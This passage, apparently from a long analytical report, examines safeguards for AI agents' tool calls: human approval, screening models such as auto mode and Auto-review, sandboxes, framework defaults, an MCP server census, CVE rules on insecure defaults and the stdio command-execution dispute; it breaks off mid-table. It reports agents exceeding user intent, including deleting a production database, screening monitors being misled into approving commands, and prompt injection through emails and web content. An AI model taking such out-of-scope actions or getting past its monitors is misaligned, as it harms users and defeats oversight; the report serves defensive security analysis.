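`20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 10`

The staff stop ten of the 20 harmful calls, and the other ten get through. They also have to judge 19,980 harmless requests. Reviewing all 20,000 requests takes about 90 hours at 16 seconds each, the median for the most basic screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, and about 184 hours at 33 seconds each. If the staff caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 17 harmful calls would get through.

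### Asking only about serious actions

One way to save reviewers' attention is to ask them only about actions that nobody can undo. IBM's CUGA agent writes code that calls tools. In Shlomov and colleagues' design, the system scans that code for tools on a sensitive list and, if it finds one, pauses until somebody confirms. With only `issue_refund` on the list, the overnight inbox would produce two or three approval requests instead of about fifteen.

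The retailer still has to choose the right tools for the list. The reply that sent a customer's home address to a stranger was as irreversible as any refund, but adding `send_reply` to the list would bring back most of the questions. A company with hundreds of tools can't easily delegate the sorting to a model either. Yan had a model label tools by consequence, based on their definitions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person cut the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. Of ten tools chosen because they were ambiguous, five received different action labels on different runs.

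### A second model in place of the person

In coding agents, the main replacement for human approval is another model that screens tool calls. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Rules first allow edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The screening model judges the rest. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block each call, leaning toward blocking, and reasons at length only about the calls it would block.

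Anthropic gives the screening model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the screening decision, and text in a stranger's email can't reach the screening model directly. For the retailer, the same design would hide the order and delivery records, so the model would have to judge a refund without evidence of whether a parcel was lost.

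In Anthropic's first published tests of the complete auto mode system, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwriting a shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of critical systems.

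In the later test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. But that result is mostly due to the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with the checks off.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, uses a model to review actions that need to leave the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that 720 of a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI needed this review. The model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the refused cases, so a person had to step in three times instead of 720. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections across three categories of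 attack, but 90.2% when the test also covered deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review offers no guarantee, and their own red team misled it into approving commands.

An outside test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three products on routine tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs, then examined the actions that affected something outside the permitted set.

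| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved during the tasks | When rechecked later | When rechecked with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 80% | 20% |

The makers' tests mostly used commands that look dangerous, whereas Yang and colleagues tested ordinary deletions of the wrong person's files. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known it. Stronger models did not reliably do better. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete, and where, the screening models also blocked fewer legitimate actions. That sentence contained the rule used to mark the answers, so the last column shows results under close to ideal instructions.

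If auto mode caught 89% of the 20 harmful requests in the illustrative calculation, about two would get through. At the miss rates in Yang and colleagues' first column, between 11 and 19 would. Which estimate is more accurate for a given company depends on whether its harmful calls look dangerous or merely exceed what somebody meant to allow.

### Sandboxes that make asking unnecessary

Actions inside a sandbox can run without approval because mistakes there are harmless. In OpenAI's example, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Sandboxing suits programming, where most work happens in files that the user can restore. It does little for the retailer, because refunds have to take effect outside the sandbox.

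### Authority or blame

Wang and colleagues defend human participation in principle. They argue that users don't put everything they want into the prompt, so even a perfect model would lack the information to judge whether a tool call is what the user wants. They add that the same attack may also work on a model that guards another model. Some object that people can't review everything, but Wang and colleagues reply that browser makers faced the same problem with security warnings and solved it by designing better ones.

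The point about missing information is sound, and Yang and colleagues' 132 actions are good evidence for it. Their April 2026 claim that no deployed product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe is now out of date. Auto mode relies on a model alone for most of the calls it screens, and returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The opposing view is that approval mainly shifts blame to the user. Participants in Yan's second group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and they reported a high sense of control throughout. A log of those sessions would show that users repeatedly consented. If the retailer's employee approves the stranger's refund without checking it, as the sixtieth request of the morning, the log will name the employee, not the person who designed a prompt that didn't show the order.

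Both views can be right, because a person can authorize calls without approving each one. The retailer's managers do this when they decide that refunds require a matching order and a failed delivery, and software can then check every call against that rule. Stating limits in advance also changes what agents attempt. When Yang and colleagues reran 384 tasks with the limits in the request, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

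Written limits won't settle every case. A person should still judge large or unusual refunds, and needs the authority to grant them. The retailer should record both the person's answer and what the screen displayed. Then, if the screen left out the delivery record, an investigator can trace the mistake to the retailer's design instead of attributing it only to the employee.

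## What default configurations permit

An approval screen protects the retailer only if it is switched on. A product's default configuration is the settings it has before its user or operator changes any. If a developer installs an agent framework, registers `read_mail`, `read_customer_record` and `issue_refund`, and changes no other settings, the default configuration determines whether the stranger's 450-euro refund waits for a person's approval or runs immediately.

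A refund that runs unreviewed isn't proof of a permissive default, though. It can also happen in these ways:

- Somebody may have loosened a setting. The Auto-Run mode of the code editor Cursor and the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI skip approvals, but only after the user turns them on.
- The developer may have copied a template. A Python sample in OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* connects an agent to a remote MCP server with `"require_approval": "never"`. The product itself is stricter. According to the documentation of Apache ShardingSphere, a database project whose tools work with OpenAI's API, the API requires approval for such tools unless the developer disables it.
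- The framework may contain a programming error. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, cite a bug report about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves. A user who chose "Always Allow" for the harmless command `whoami` had in fact approved `/bin/zsh`, a shell that can run any command.

A vendor can correct a default or a bug in the next release, but the release won't necessarily change a setting a user has chosen, and it won't change code a developer has already copied from a tutorial.

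Wang and colleagues blur this distinction. They class Auto-Run and YOLO mode as "default-open" and attribute every public incident in their collection to default-open systems. One was the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025, which they trace elsewhere to a sandbox that allowed writes to production during a development task. The sandbox allowed too much access, but that doesn't establish that untouched factory settings caused the incidents.

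### What a default can control

Separate defaults determine which tools may run and whether a person is asked first. The retailer might want `read_mail` to run without approval, `issue_refund` to wait for an employee's approval, and calls to any other tool to fail.

Other defaults limit what the agent's process can reach once a tool is running. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off and can write only in its workspace, whereas Aider, an open-source coding agent, has no sandbox.

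Defaults also control who can connect. A server that listens only on the loopback interface accepts connections from its own machine, while one that listens on all interfaces accepts them from any computer that can reach it over the network. If such a server also runs without authentication, a stranger could call `issue_refund` directly, without having to email the retailer.

Logging defaults affect what an investigator can find out afterwards. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has built-in tracing that covers tools and approvals. The AI SDK, a similar library from Vercel, by default runs a tool without attaching approval information to the call, according to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*. If the developer instead writes a rule that returns `approved`, the library records an automatic approval before it runs the tool, so an investigator can see that a rule allowed the call.

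### Do frameworks run any registered tool?

A common complaint is that default configurations permit too much. In *Why AI Agent Authorization Is Still Unsolved in 2026*, Grice, who is building a competing authorization product, examines LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, the OpenAI Agents SDK and MCP, and concludes that "tool registration is permissive by default" in all of them. The table compares this claim with vendors' documentation and, for CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and the coding agents, with the survey by Wang and colleagues.

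| Product | As of | With settings unchanged | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Nov 2026 | The tool runs | Add review middleware and list the tools to pause |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer's own functions | Nov 2026 | The tool runs | Set `needs_approval` on each tool |
| OpenAI API, remote MCP tools | Undated | The call waits for approval | Set `require_approval` to `never` to skip the wait |
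| Microsoft Agent Framework | Undated | The tool runs | Mark each function that needs approval |
| Vercel AI SDK | Undated | The tool runs | Set `toolApproval` |
| CrewAI | Apr 2026 | No approval rule reported | Limit the tools for each task, or add guardrails |
| Google ADK | Apr 2026 | No approval rule reported | Narrow the OAuth scopes, or isolate the runtime |
| Claude Code | Apr 2026 | Asked about dangerous actions; auto mode has since become the starting mode | Change the mode or write permission rules |
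| Codex | Apr 2026 | Runs in a sandbox and asks before leaving it | Choose another sandbox mode |
| Gemini CLI | Apr 2026 | Restricted; asks before acting | Expand permissions or edit the policy file |
| Cursor | Apr 2026 | Edits files without asking; asks about shell commands | Turn on Auto-Run |
| Copilot CLI | Apr 2026 | Requires the user to trust each directory | Allow or deny tools by flag, or turn on YOLO mode |
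| Aider | Apr 2026 | Runs without a sandbox | Supply isolation from outside |

The complaint is accurate for most of the libraries. In LangChain, human review is middleware, an optional component that the developer adds to the agent. Microsoft likewise has developers mark the functions that need approval. If the retailer builds its agent with any of these libraries and adds no check, `issue_refund` runs as soon as the model calls it. But the complaint isn't accurate for most of the coding agents, or for remote MCP tools in OpenAI's API.

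At least two of the frameworks Grice discusses now support checks on individual calls at the moment they happen, though developers have to write these checks themselves. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a condition, called `when`, that uses a call's arguments to determine whether to pause. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* allows `needs_approval` to be a function that determines whether each call needs approval. Grice's claim that the frameworks have no such layer, and that developers decide in advance which tools need approval, is therefore no longer true of these two.

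OpenAI ships both kinds of default. Codex comes with a sandbox and can use Auto-review, the reviewing model described in the previous section. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit Auto-review, and tells developers to add their own review and enforcement.

Coding agents ask for approval by default and libraries don't, for practical reasons. The maker of a coding agent supplies the tools and the interface for asking the user, so it knows that a shell command can delete files, and it has someone to ask. A library's maker doesn't know what tools developers will add, such as `issue_refund`, or whether anyone will be watching when they run. LangChain's review step also needs a checkpointer, a component that saves the agent's state while it waits, so turning review on by default would break programs without one. A library could still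 refuse to run a tool until the developer has specified how to treat it.

OpenClaw is missing from the table because published descriptions of its defaults conflict. Wang and colleagues report a layered default that denies tools at the agent level and allows them inside the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues, using a March 2026 release, write that the default configuration runs tool calls based on the model's reasoning alone. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call such agents "insecure by default", referring to the overall design, which combines untrusted input, autonomy, extensions and privileged access. They did not measure any settings.

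### Switching review on can leave the default in place

The retailer's developer might add LangChain's review middleware and list `issue_refund`. Calls to that tool then pause for review, but a tool without an entry is "auto-approved by default", according to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*. If a colleague adds `issue_store_credit` a month later and forgets to list it, the agent can issue credit without anyone's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's case for default deny applies to the review list as much as to the tools themselves.

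Microsoft's framework offers a similar list for MCP servers. Chaganti, in *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*, recommends listing the destructive tools so that they pause for approval while the read-only ones run automatically. This works for the tools the developer knows about, but a destructive tool that the server's owner adds later wouldn't be on the list. Strands Agents, another framework, has an optional approval handler that, once added, sends a person any call that isn't already allowed or trusted, so a forgotten tool leads to an extra approval request instead of an unreviewed call.

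Conditions on the arguments can also fail because LangChain evaluates the `when` condition again after the reviewer has answered. If the condition no longer holds, the middleware ignores the answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, the retailer might ask for review only once the day's refunds have passed 1,000 euros. A refund pauses at 11 p.m., the day's total resets at midnight, and a manager rejects the refund at nine the next morning. The condition no longer holds, so the refund runs despite the rejection. LangChain tells developers that the condition must give the same result both times, which a running total can't guarantee unless the program stores the first result.

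OpenAI's sample code pauses an email for approval if the subject line contains the word "refund". But the model writes the subject line, so an email headed "Your order" would go out unreviewed, whatever it promised the customer. The sample shows how the approval feature works, but a retailer that copied it as a safeguard would have a rule that the model could bypass by accident.

### The census of MCP servers

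*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, September 2026) examined the servers that developers have published in the public MCP registry. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and the study obtained source code for 14,353 of them. It then used a scanner to search the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness.

The most common weakness was network exposure without authentication, which covers servers that listen on all interfaces, turn authentication off, or accept requests from web pages on any site. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.6%. Kraishan then read a sample of 42 flagged findings and judged 30 of them to be real, which gives a corrected share:

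`1,373 / 14,353 × 30 / 42 = 6.8%`

The 95% interval runs from 5.4% to 7.9%. The correction matters far more for command injection, which lets a caller run their own commands on the server. The scanner flagged 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of 42 findings were true positives, so the corrected share is 0.18%. The raw share was six times too high, which is a good reason to distrust scanner counts that nobody has checked by hand. Kraishan labelled all the findings alone, so the corrections depend on one person's judgment.

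Kraishan concludes that one in nine servers is exposed, but that figure is the uncorrected share of servers with any high-severity finding. The corrected share for unauthenticated exposure is closer to one in fifteen.

The corrected figure still counts programs whose code would accept unauthenticated connections. Kraishan contacted no running servers, so the figure does not show how many a stranger can reach. Some of these programs may be behind a firewall, and others may not be running anywhere, since about half of the scanned servers had no stars on GitHub. The figure may also miss some exposed servers, because a company can deploy sound code with bad settings. The next section explains the dispute over whether an open server on a user's own machine is a vulnerability at all.

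Kraishan argues that defaults cause the exposure, because a few recurring lines account for most of it and are the easiest option in current templates and frameworks. This is plausible, but the study didn't trace the lines to particular templates, so the 6.8% includes developers who kept a default, copied an example or opened their server on purpose. High-severity findings appeared in 44% of servers that declared SSE, an older way of connecting that MCP has deprecated, and in 12% of those that declared the current HTTP transport. Kraishan takes SSE as a sign of older, less maintained code. If so, better defaults in new releases would leave many of the worst servers unchanged.

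The census is also relevant to lasting approvals, because a server can change after it is approved. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, and MCP does not notify installed clients of such a move. Most of these were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it would not show a change in what `send_reply` does. Among the servers that changed anything they advertised, at least half did so on the day they first appeared. A host that doesn't pin its tools therefore relies on a description that may be out of date within hours.

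### Settings in public OpenClaw files

To see how operators had configured OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 for its settings file, `openclaw.json`, and found 104 files in 88 repositories. They could parse 82 of the files, and checked each of these for restrictions on running commands, a sandbox, and authentication at the gateway, which determines who can send the agent requests.

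| Files | Number | Restrict commands | Use a sandbox | Authenticate at the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of users' own settings | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All parsed files, including templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

The row for backups is the most informative. Four in five of these users had authentication in place, yet none had limited what the agent could do once a request got in. With this configuration, the retailer's agent would authenticate incoming requests but still follow instructions in a stranger's email. The survey doesn't establish whether the users chose authentication or a setup program wrote it into the file for them, so it can't show that they cared about security and overlooked the other settings. If a setup program wrote it, the row mostly shows that people keep the settings they are given.

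OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances, and the survey covers only 36 backups from people who chose to publish their settings. A careful company is unlikely to put its configuration on GitHub. Even if the backups were a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9.7%. The files also wouldn't show protection outside OpenClaw, such as running the whole program in a virtual machine. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many hobbyists leave the restrictive settings off, but weak evidence about businesses.

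Templates may help to explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues downloaded 393 community templates from two collections. The templates are for OpenClaw's personality file, which tells the model how to behave. They found no security instructions in 55% of the templates, and neither collection contained a settings file. An agent set up from such a template can therefore still do whatever the product's own settings permit. Some operators had tried the stricter settings and given up. One reported that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day and switched to a weaker mode.

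### What loosening a setting does to attacks

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory how much a permissive setting helps an attacker, which counts of exposed code and settings files don't show. The researchers built eight types of agent, modelled on frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGPT, and ran them all on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. The agents worked through 91 research questions while the researchers subjected them to 14 kinds of attack over several turns. The researchers then compared a standard configuration with permissive ones that each loosened a single setting, for example by allowing more tools, more retries or a weaker sandbox.

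The rate of security breaks rose from 0.22 to 0.49 for code-execution abuse, from 0.18 to 0.46 for attacks on delegation between agents, and from 0.58 to 0.81 for attacks that run up the operator's costs. It changed by less than 0.10 for poisoned search material and manipulated plans. This last result is perhaps the most useful for the retailer, because tighter settings can limit how much an agent spends or what code it runs, but they do much less to protect an agent that relies on a false statement in an email.

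The "standard" configuration was the researchers' own baseline, and they don't show that it matches what any vendor ships, so the experiment measures the effect of loosening a setting, not the safety of a factory default. Breaks include acting on an instruction from the wrong party and storing a corrupted goal, as well as running harmful code. The model dates from 2024, and current models may resist more of these attacks, so the direction of the change is better evidence than the rates.

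The three studies measured different things, so their figures should not be combined. Kraishan's 6.8% is a share of published programs, the zero for sandboxes is a share of settings files that people chose to make public, and 0.49 is a rate of breaks under deliberate attack. Multiplying 6.8% by 0.49 would not give the probability that an attacker takes over an MCP server. Estimating that would require knowing which servers strangers can reach, what those servers can do, and how often anyone attacks them.

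### The case for permissive defaults

Permissive defaults make a product easier to adopt. A developer trying out a framework wants the first tool call to work, and may switch to a rival if the framework requires a policy file first. Wang and colleagues describe closed defaults as safe but obstructive, and users tend to relax them, partly because of the approval fatigue covered in the previous section. If most users switch off a strict default, it might protect fewer of them than a moderate default that they would keep.

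Many experiments also carry little risk. OpenAI's guide to remote MCP tools advises developers to use approvals when they share sensitive data, but its example skips approval for a server that offers only public, read-only documentation. Asking a person to approve each documentation search would waste time. The same is true of `read_mail` on a test inbox. This reasoning no longer applies when the developer connects the real payment service and keeps the settings from the experiment, and the libraries' defaults include nothing to signal that change.

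Automated jobs are the hardest case for a default that asks for approval. OwnSona's *8.3 Responses API*, part of the manual for a small MCP project, recommends turning approval off for backend services with "no human in the loop". If the retailer's agent starts at three in the morning and pauses at the first refund, no customer gets an answer until somebody arrives. This is a sound argument against asking for approval, but not against other limits. An unattended job can still have a fixed list of tools, a limit on each refund and a daily cap, and it can leave anything else until morning.

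Much of the case for permissive defaults shows that a framework shouldn't stop and ask about every call, but not that it should run every call. A library could let read-only tools run freely and require the developer to choose a rule for any tool that changes something. This would take one extra line of code when registering `issue_refund`. The library would have to rely on developers to label read-only tools honestly, and some developers would write "allow" just to clear the error message. A later section covers proposals to make such defaults mandatory.

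## Is an unsafe default configuration a vulnerability?

Suppose the retailer builds its agent with a library that runs every registered tool by default. The retailer keeps that setting and loses 450 euros because of a stranger's email. If the default is a vulnerability in the library, the supplier can expect a public record of it, and security scanners at other companies will flag the library. If it is the retailer's own mistake, those companies may never hear of it.

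The public record would be a CVE record, an entry in the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, and many CNAs are the suppliers of the products concerned. A supplier therefore often decides first whether its own default is a vulnerability. If the problem is already public and the supplier declines to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization, called a Root, must decide.

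### The CVE rules on defaults

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that permit "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Rule 4.1.3 and its sub-rules apply this definition to default configurations.

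| Rule | Situation | Is it a vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3 | The default settings are insecure | It should count |
| 4.1.3.2 | A default causes surprising or poorly documented security behavior | It should count |
| 4.1.3.3 | A default enables direct exploitation | It should count |
| 4.1.3.4 | A default is consistently well documented and widely known | The CNA may decide that it doesn't count |
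| 4.1.3.5 | An authorized user made a well-documented or commonly understood change to the default | It should not count |
| 4.1.3.6 | The supplier calls its default a vulnerability, or changes the default to address one | Other CNAs should agree that it counts |

"Should" marks a recommendation and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA, so none of these outcomes is mandatory. The CNA's only firm duty is to make a reasonable effort to understand the default settings (rule 4.1.3.1). The CVE Program expects these decisions to require judgment and to be disputed more often than most.

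An earlier version of the rule recommended treating all insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. In a discussion on GitHub, the CVE Program considered the complaint that "insecure" means different things to different people, and took up the "element of surprise" as a better test. One draft recommended excluding open defaults that are well documented and widely known. The adopted rule only permits CNAs to exclude them, so a CNA can still issue a record for such a default.

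Rule 4.1.3.5 covers several cases from the previous section. A user who turns on Cursor's Auto-Run has changed a setting, as has a developer who copies `"require_approval": "never"` from OpenAI's sample, so neither action should lead to a CVE record.

CVE records usually also list a type of weakness from a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The type for insecure defaults is CWE-1188. MITRE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* (2019) applies it to products that start with an insecure default that the installer, administrator or maintainer is supposed to change. According to MITRE, developers choose such defaults because they like a product to be open and easy to use at first and assume the administrator will tighten the settings. In early December 2026, a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response center, listed 567 vulnerabilities of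 this type.

One of the newest records concerns Mobilerun, a framework for agents that operate phones. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, published it in late November 2026, while a proposed fix was still waiting for the maintainers' approval. VulDB rated the flaw as medium because an attacker needs local access. An October 2026 record for Unreal Engine, a game engine, shows the pattern more clearly. The engine can restrict the kinds of web address a game may open, but its filter is empty by default and allows all of them, including those that run a file on the player's computer.

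CWE-1188 and the CVE rules treat documentation differently. OpenAI tells developers who use its Agents SDK to add their own review of tool calls. Under CWE-1188, this advice is evidence of a weakness because it shows that OpenAI expects developers to change the default. But it is also evidence that the default is well documented, which is a reason not to issue a record under CVE rule 4.1.3.4.

### From an injected email to a vulnerability

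The case for treating an agent's permissive default as a vulnerability can be set out as follows:

1. With its settings unchanged, the product lets text from someone without authority cause an act that the user did not authorize.
2. Such an act violates the product's explicit or implicit security policy.
3. A condition in a product that allows a violation of its security policy is a vulnerability.
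4. Therefore the default is a vulnerability.

Premise 3 follows the CVE definition closely. The CVE Program also asks for a security impact, such as more access for an attacker. A refund paid to a stranger seems to qualify.

Premise 1 depends partly on the model. If the model ignores nearly all injected instructions, the act is rare, but a flaw that works once in a thousand attempts is still exploitable. The word "authorize" is a bigger problem. A supplier can argue that the developer authorized every refund by registering `issue_refund`. But Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it may do, and the retailer registered the tool to repay customers, not strangers.

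Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument because it doesn't specify whose policy counts. The stranger's refund violates the retailer's policy, but the library followed its own policy, as far as its manual describes one, which is to run registered tools when the model calls them. If any customer's policy could count as the product's implicit policy, a text editor would have a vulnerability whenever somebody used it to delete a file their employer wanted to keep. An implicit policy must therefore be one that users can reasonably attribute to the product, based on its documentation, its labels or what similar products do. The rules on surprise and on well-known defaults in effect test whether users can reasonably do so.

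### Three defaults

The first example is a library with a ready-made shell tool. Once a developer registers the tool, it runs every command without asking, as the first page of the manual explains. Premise 1 holds if the agent also reads email from strangers. But nobody who has read the manual could expect the library to ask first, so a CNA may exclude the default under rule 4.1.3.4. Someone could reply that the default enables direct exploitation, although an attack that works only if a model follows the attacker's instructions is arguably indirect. The CVE Program doesn't define "direct". This default probably doesn't merit a CVE record, but the retailer should certainly change it. An assistant that came with the shell tool switched on and a mailbox connected would be harder to excuse.

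Suppose a product starts in a mode called "read-only". The mode blocks `issue_refund` and `send_reply` but lets the agent fetch web pages, and a page request can send a customer's home address to whoever runs the site. The supplier can truthfully say that the agent changed nothing, but most users would take "read-only" to mean that the agent can't send their data anywhere, and the supplier chose that label. Of the three defaults, this one best fits the rule on surprising behavior. A sentence deep in the manual wouldn't make the behavior widely known, although renaming the mode might.

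A server that by default accepts connections from the whole network without a password is the clearest case of a vulnerability, because a stranger can exploit it directly by calling `issue_refund`, without manipulating a model. The supplier can't easily defend this default by saying that authorization is optional in MCP. Under rule 4.2.14, if a specification can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely must get its own record.

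If the server listens only on the user's own machine, the supplier has a better case, because only programs already running there can connect, and they can presumably do much of what the user can. But the browser is one of those programs, and the Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious website may be able to reach a local server through it. The protocol recommends that local servers either use the stdio transport, which only the client can access, or require a token. GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, has a CVE record because a web page could make it run commands on the machine of anyone running it locally.

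### The dispute over MCP's local servers

The most public argument about an unsafe design in agent software concerns stdio. An application starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, such as `python mail_server.py`, and exchanges messages with the process over stdio. The official development kits run whatever command the application gives them. In January 2026 OX Security, which sells software-security tools, reported this to Anthropic as a flaw in the kits. Anthropic answered that the behavior was "expected" and declined to change it. OX published its findings in April, after telling Anthropic of its plan and hearing no objection. By then MCP belonged to the Linux Foundation, but Anthropic still maintained the kits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

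The rest of Anthropic's answer is known only through OX. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that Anthropic called the design a secure default and left input checking to developers. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on the record. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another statement to OX, in which Anthropic rejected the report because the user has to approve "the file change". That reason fits a coding agent that edits a settings file but not the development kits, which change no file when they start a server, so Anthropic may have been answering a narrower complaint.

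Anthropic amended its security policy after the report. The policy now advises caution with MCP adapters, especially those that use stdio, and makes developers responsible for securing their own code.

#### Who has to control the command

Harm follows only if someone the operator doesn't trust can set the command or arguments that start the server. If the retailer's developer writes `python mail_server.py` into the agent's code and nobody else can change it, a stranger's email can't affect what runs. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVE records for products in which somebody else could set the command.

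| Who could set the command | Product and CVE record |
|---|---|
| Anyone able to reach the product's interface, without logging in | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
| A logged-in user | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), where anyone could register |
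| A user limited to approved programs but free to choose their arguments | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
| Someone who sent the server a type of configuration that its interface didn't offer | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |
| The author of web content that the agent read | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |

Of these products, only Windsurf, a code editor, could be attacked through prompt injection alone. Its agent could edit the MCP configuration, and the editor then ran the new command without asking the user. In the other products, the attacker needed access to the application or, for GPT Researcher, a victim who opened a web page.

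A product can be unsafe even if it has no vulnerability record. LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach it set the command, and OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet. OX reported this on 11 January, and the maintainers first gave a substantive response on 18 March. OX's advisory still lists LangFlow without an identifier.

OX's best-known figure, up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, is an estimate. It isn't a count of the systems an attacker could take over, because an installation isn't exposed in this way if its developer fixed the command. OX also counted over 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The strongest evidence that the problem occurs in practice is that OX ran commands on six live platforms.

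#### Whether the development kits are at fault

Anthropic's position is reasonable when the developer sets a fixed command. This part of the kit is meant to start another program, and an attacker who can choose the server gains little from also choosing the command, since the server is itself a program. The Model Context Protocol's security policy states that a malicious local server can already run any code and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". VentureBeat gives the related counterargument that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the malicious code one layer down.

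But that boundary holds only if whoever chose the command was entitled to, and in OX's cases they weren't. OX argues that the kits didn't warn developers of this danger. Twelve records in separate products suggest that many developers overlooked it, which is some evidence that the behavior is surprising. However, letting strangers choose a command to run on a server is an old and well-known mistake.

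OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposed two remedies. The first is to have the developer define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only among them. This is stricter than the lists in Flowise and Upsonic, which OX bypassed because they approved program names but didn't restrict the arguments. The second is a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which a developer would have to turn on. Many developers would probably turn it on without thinking, and it would then block nothing. Even so, the unsafe behavior would no longer surprise them, and under rule 4.1.3.5 the resulting risk would count as the developer's choice.

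The August 2026 rules support the way the records turned out. The kits have no default command, so this is hardly a default configuration, and rule 4.2.14 fits better. It requires a single record for a specification that nobody can use securely, but separate records for the products at fault if a secure use exists. Fixing the command is a secure use. The drawback is that no record for the kits exists to warn the next developer who builds on them.

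### Replies of "intended behavior"

Other suppliers answered OX in much the same way as Anthropic. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, LangChain left it to application developers to check untrusted input, and FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, replied that stdio starts a subprocess by design. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that Microsoft also called the behavior expected. It summarizes the suppliers' case as an argument for flexibility, in which a universal protocol shouldn't restrict what developers can run. For Gemini CLI, Google's reply was "Known issue, no CVE, no fix planned near-term." flyingpenguin counts this as the same answer, but Google acknowledged a problem rather than defending the design.

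Cursor replied that its user "must click accept" before the agent edits the MCP configuration. This is a better defense than the others because it points to an actual decision by the user, but its strength depends on what the user sees. OX reports that users of these coding agents could approve the edit without knowing its contents, and few of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command even when they could see it. The Model Context Protocol now requires clients that offer one-click setup of local servers to show the exact command in full and get explicit approval before running it. Such a client breaks a written rule if it hides the command, which makes the argument's second premise much easier to establish.

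Suppliers also told OX that the code ran inside a sandbox. OX accepted that this protects other users' data, but noted that an intruder could still use the supplier's computers, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

An academic study from the year before met with similar replies. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight coding agents, which they kept anonymous, and could run arbitrary commands through five of them in their default settings without any approval by the user. They list 15 issues that they disclosed to the makers:

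| Status | Issues | Examples |
|---|---|---|
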